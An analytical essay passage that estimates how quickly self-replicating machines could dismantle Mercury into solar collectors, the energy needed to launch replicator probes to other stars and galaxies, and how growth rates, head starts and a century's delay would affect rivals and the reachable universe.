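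Denain and Ho also defend working out future technologies from known physics. They cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. They admit that they picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's result also shows the limits of the method, because the rocket equation showed that spaceflight was possible but not when it would happen.

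Vasco Grilo similarly argues, in a comment on Moorhouse's interview with Binder, that the analyses show fast growth is possible but not how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses Binder's roughly yearly doubling as a forecast. For Mercury, machines must be able to make all their own parts, somebody must pay for the seed, governments must allow the work, and the builders must prefer Mercury to the asteroids. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 24 per cent.

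Rivals have a reason to grow fast because physical output matters for military power, as Binder and Moorhouse discuss in the interview. Armstrong and Sandberg add that expansion doesn't need everyone's support, since religious groups, space enthusiasts or people escaping a dominant power might each attempt it. These arguments make it more likely that somebody would try, but not that a factory can copy its own chips.

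### Launching before the planet is gone

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the energy needed to send replicators to every reachable galaxy. A fixed launcher near the Sun would accelerate each probe, so the probe would need a rocket only to slow down on arrival. The version that needs the most energy uses fusion rockets. Each 30-gram replicator needs a 15-tonne probe, launched at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and two probes go to each of 762 million galaxies.

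The probes' total kinetic energy is 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, about three-quarters of Mercury's binding energy. If the launcher is 50 per cent efficient and a full swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output, the time needed is

1.37 × 10³⁰ / (½ × ⅓ × 3.8 × 10²⁶) = 21,600 seconds,

or six hours. One per cent of the swarm could do it in 25 days. In the 31-year plan, the working collectors already deliver nearly that much power when the last of Mercury leaves.

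Very inefficient collectors would also be good enough. With film that turns only 1 per cent of sunlight into power, 1 per cent of a swarm would collect enough energy for the launches in a little over two years. In the baseline case, the launchers would have lifted the material for that much ten-gram film about two years before Mercury reached its heat limit, some 45 years after work on the first replicator began. The launches therefore need not wait the 22,000 years it would take to remove the whole planet.

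Expansion to nearby stars could start much sooner. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation, a probe carrying a 30-gram replicator and launched at 10 per cent of the speed of light would weigh only about 100 grams. The launch would take 9 × 10¹³ joules, which Mercury's first square kilometre of collectors could supply in just over eight hours. The probe would also need a fusion rocket, and nobody knows how to build one that small.

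The table applies the same method to larger programmes, with two probes for each target. The 10¹⁹ watts in the second column is roughly the power that can be used on Mercury at its heat limit, with a surface at 1,000 K and *w* = 1.

| Programme | With 10¹⁹ W | With 1% of a swarm | With a full swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-gram replicators to every star in the Milky Way, at 10% of light speed | 52 days | 35 seconds | Less than a second |
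| 30-gram replicators to every reachable galaxy, at 80% | 9,000 years | 25 days | 6 hours |
| 500-tonne replicators to every star in the Milky Way, at 10% | 2 million years | 19 years | 68 days |
| 500-tonne replicators to every reachable galaxy, at 80% | 140 billion years | 1 million years | 11,400 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit for a replicator, based on Freitas's 1980 design. A full swarm would need between 754 and 11,400 years, depending on the rocket, to send replicators that heavy to every reachable galaxy. Heavy replicators could therefore delay a complete launch programme far more than slow work on Mercury would. Aiming for clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

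Heavy replicators need not delay the first departures much. Sending one 500-tonne replicator to a nearby star at 10 per cent of the speed of light would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ joules, which is two and a half years of world energy use at the 2019 rate. With 10¹⁹ watts available, a replicator could leave every two and a half minutes. Each could build its own swarm on arrival, so the builders would not have to launch everything from the solar system.

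The six-hour estimate is based only on energy requirements. A probe accelerating at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would need 11 hours to reach 80 per cent of the speed of light, and its launch track would have to be longer than the distance from the Sun to Neptune. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using lasers or particle beams to avoid building such long tracks.

Fuel could be a better reason to mine much of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission version uses 231 million probes, each weighing 35 tonnes, nearly all of it uranium-235. They estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium, but less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is that isotope. The probes would need about a third of Mercury's uranium-235, so if uranium were spread evenly, miners would have to process about a third of the planet. Uranium tends to collect in rock instead of metal, so they could probably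 get enough without digging into the core. Fusion fuel would have to come from elsewhere, since Mercury has so little hydrogen.

Armstrong and Sandberg also warn that dust within the Milky Way might prevent launching fast probes to other galaxies directly from the Sun. They propose staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy. Getting there would take at least 10,000 years, far longer than any likely delay in building a swarm of light collectors.

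### Who gets ahead

A delay of a century matters more to rivals on Earth. If two rivals start with equal seeds and grow at the same rate, the leader's advantage depends on the number of doublings during its head start.

| Doubling time | Advantage with a one-year lead | With a five-year lead | With a ten-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 180 times | 33,000 times |
| 18 months | 1.6 times | 10 times | 100 times |
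| 3 years | 1.3 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 5 years | 1.1 times | 2 times | 4 times |

If machinery doubled every month, a one-year lead would give the leader about 4,100 times as much machinery as its rival. With a three-year lead, the leader would reach Mercury's heat limit before the rival had started.

The essay on three stages of competition gives the example of a builder who invests $500 million. A rival who notices four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, because the first builder's collectors would by then have multiplied 80-fold. That implies a doubling time of just under eight months. If doubling took 18 months, catching up would cost about $3.2 billion, and if it took three years, about $1.3 billion. Many more governments and companies could afford those amounts.

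kokotajlod argued that such a gap would not open in the first place. Machines that can copy themselves in space can presumably do so on Earth too, so everyone who had them would race to expand, and nobody would let a rival get a year ahead. JordanStone replied that a weaker country could still overtake the leader by investing heavily in space while others concentrated on growth at home. Another commenter doubted that anyone could do this secretly, because developing the missing technology might take an effort larger than the Apollo programme.

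Another objection to the essay was that the Earth has enough room for growth for one country to dominate without going to space. Waste heat limits that growth. After six doublings of 2019 energy use, the world would use 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, equal to about 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. After ten, the figure would be about 15 per cent, enough to heat the planet severely. Solar panels would add less heat than other sources, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

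If growth on Earth stopped between those two levels, a project on Mercury that began with one square kilometre would overtake Earth after 19 to 23 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that would take 28 to 34 years from the first working replicator, and Mercury would still be at least nine doublings from its heat limit. The balance of power could therefore shift to space decades before anyone completed a swarm, and the time taken to finish one would have little effect on who led.

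Once builders reach the heat limit, an early lead would matter less if rivals could mine separately. Suppose one builder is five years ahead and its machinery doubles every year, so it has 32 times as much as its rival. If both eventually lift material at the same fixed rate, then ten years after the second builder reaches that rate, the leader will have lifted only about one and a half times as much. But rivals on Mercury would share the same surface and the same limit on waste heat, so a leader already at the limit would have to cut back before anyone else could mine. Rivals could avoid that conflict by mining separate asteroids. Near the Sun, they could still shade one another's collectors by building closer in, up to the point where the collectors became too hot to work.

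Slower growth would also give institutions more time. With monthly doublings, Mercury would reach its heat limit in under three years, but with 18-month doublings it would take 48 years. For comparison, the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature a little over nine years after the first satellite reached orbit. *How to make the future better* lists the chance to grab unowned resources in the solar system as one reason to work on space governance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Moorhouse, treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger. Such a takeover could happen on Earth before anyone had built a factory on Mercury.

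More time would not necessarily favour latecomers. JordanStone points out that early control of asteroids, launch capacity or military positions could create advantages that later AI could not easily undo. But researchers at Forethought discuss whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. That seems more plausible when doubling takes years, because a late starter has longer to copy the leader's methods.

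### How much is finally reached

The universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but a century's delay makes little difference. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord puts the present distance to the farthest galaxies that a signal sent today at the speed of light could reach at about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year, which removes roughly one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable volume.

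Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes, launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light, could reach about 4.13 billion galaxies. A century's delay would put fewer than 100 of them out of reach. Waiting 22,000 years for the whole of Mercury to be dismantled would put at most about 20,000 out of reach, or one in 200,000.

Probe speed affects how many galaxies can be reached far more than a century's delay does. Probes could reach 762 million galaxies at 80 per cent of the speed of light, but only 116 million at 50 per cent. Interpolating between these figures suggests that launching probes one or two metres per second faster would make up for a century's delay.

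Dust between the galaxies could matter even more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 of the fastest probes would have to set out for the most distant galaxies for one to arrive. In their formula, this number grows exponentially with the amount of dangerous dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known case that delay loses value, because stars are always burning fuel that could have supported enormous numbers of people. But Bostrom concluded that, from a utilitarian point of view, safety matters much more than speed, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Armstrong and Sandberg cite the paper when they argue that a vast empty universe gives humanity more reason to protect its future.

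Measured only by the number of reachable galaxies, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than one in 44 million. Delay could also increase that chance, because a civilisation confined to one planet is exposed to disasters that a more widely spread one could survive. If the risk from such disasters were one in 10,000 a year, waiting a century would reduce the expected value of the future by about 1 per cent, over 400,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach as the universe expands.
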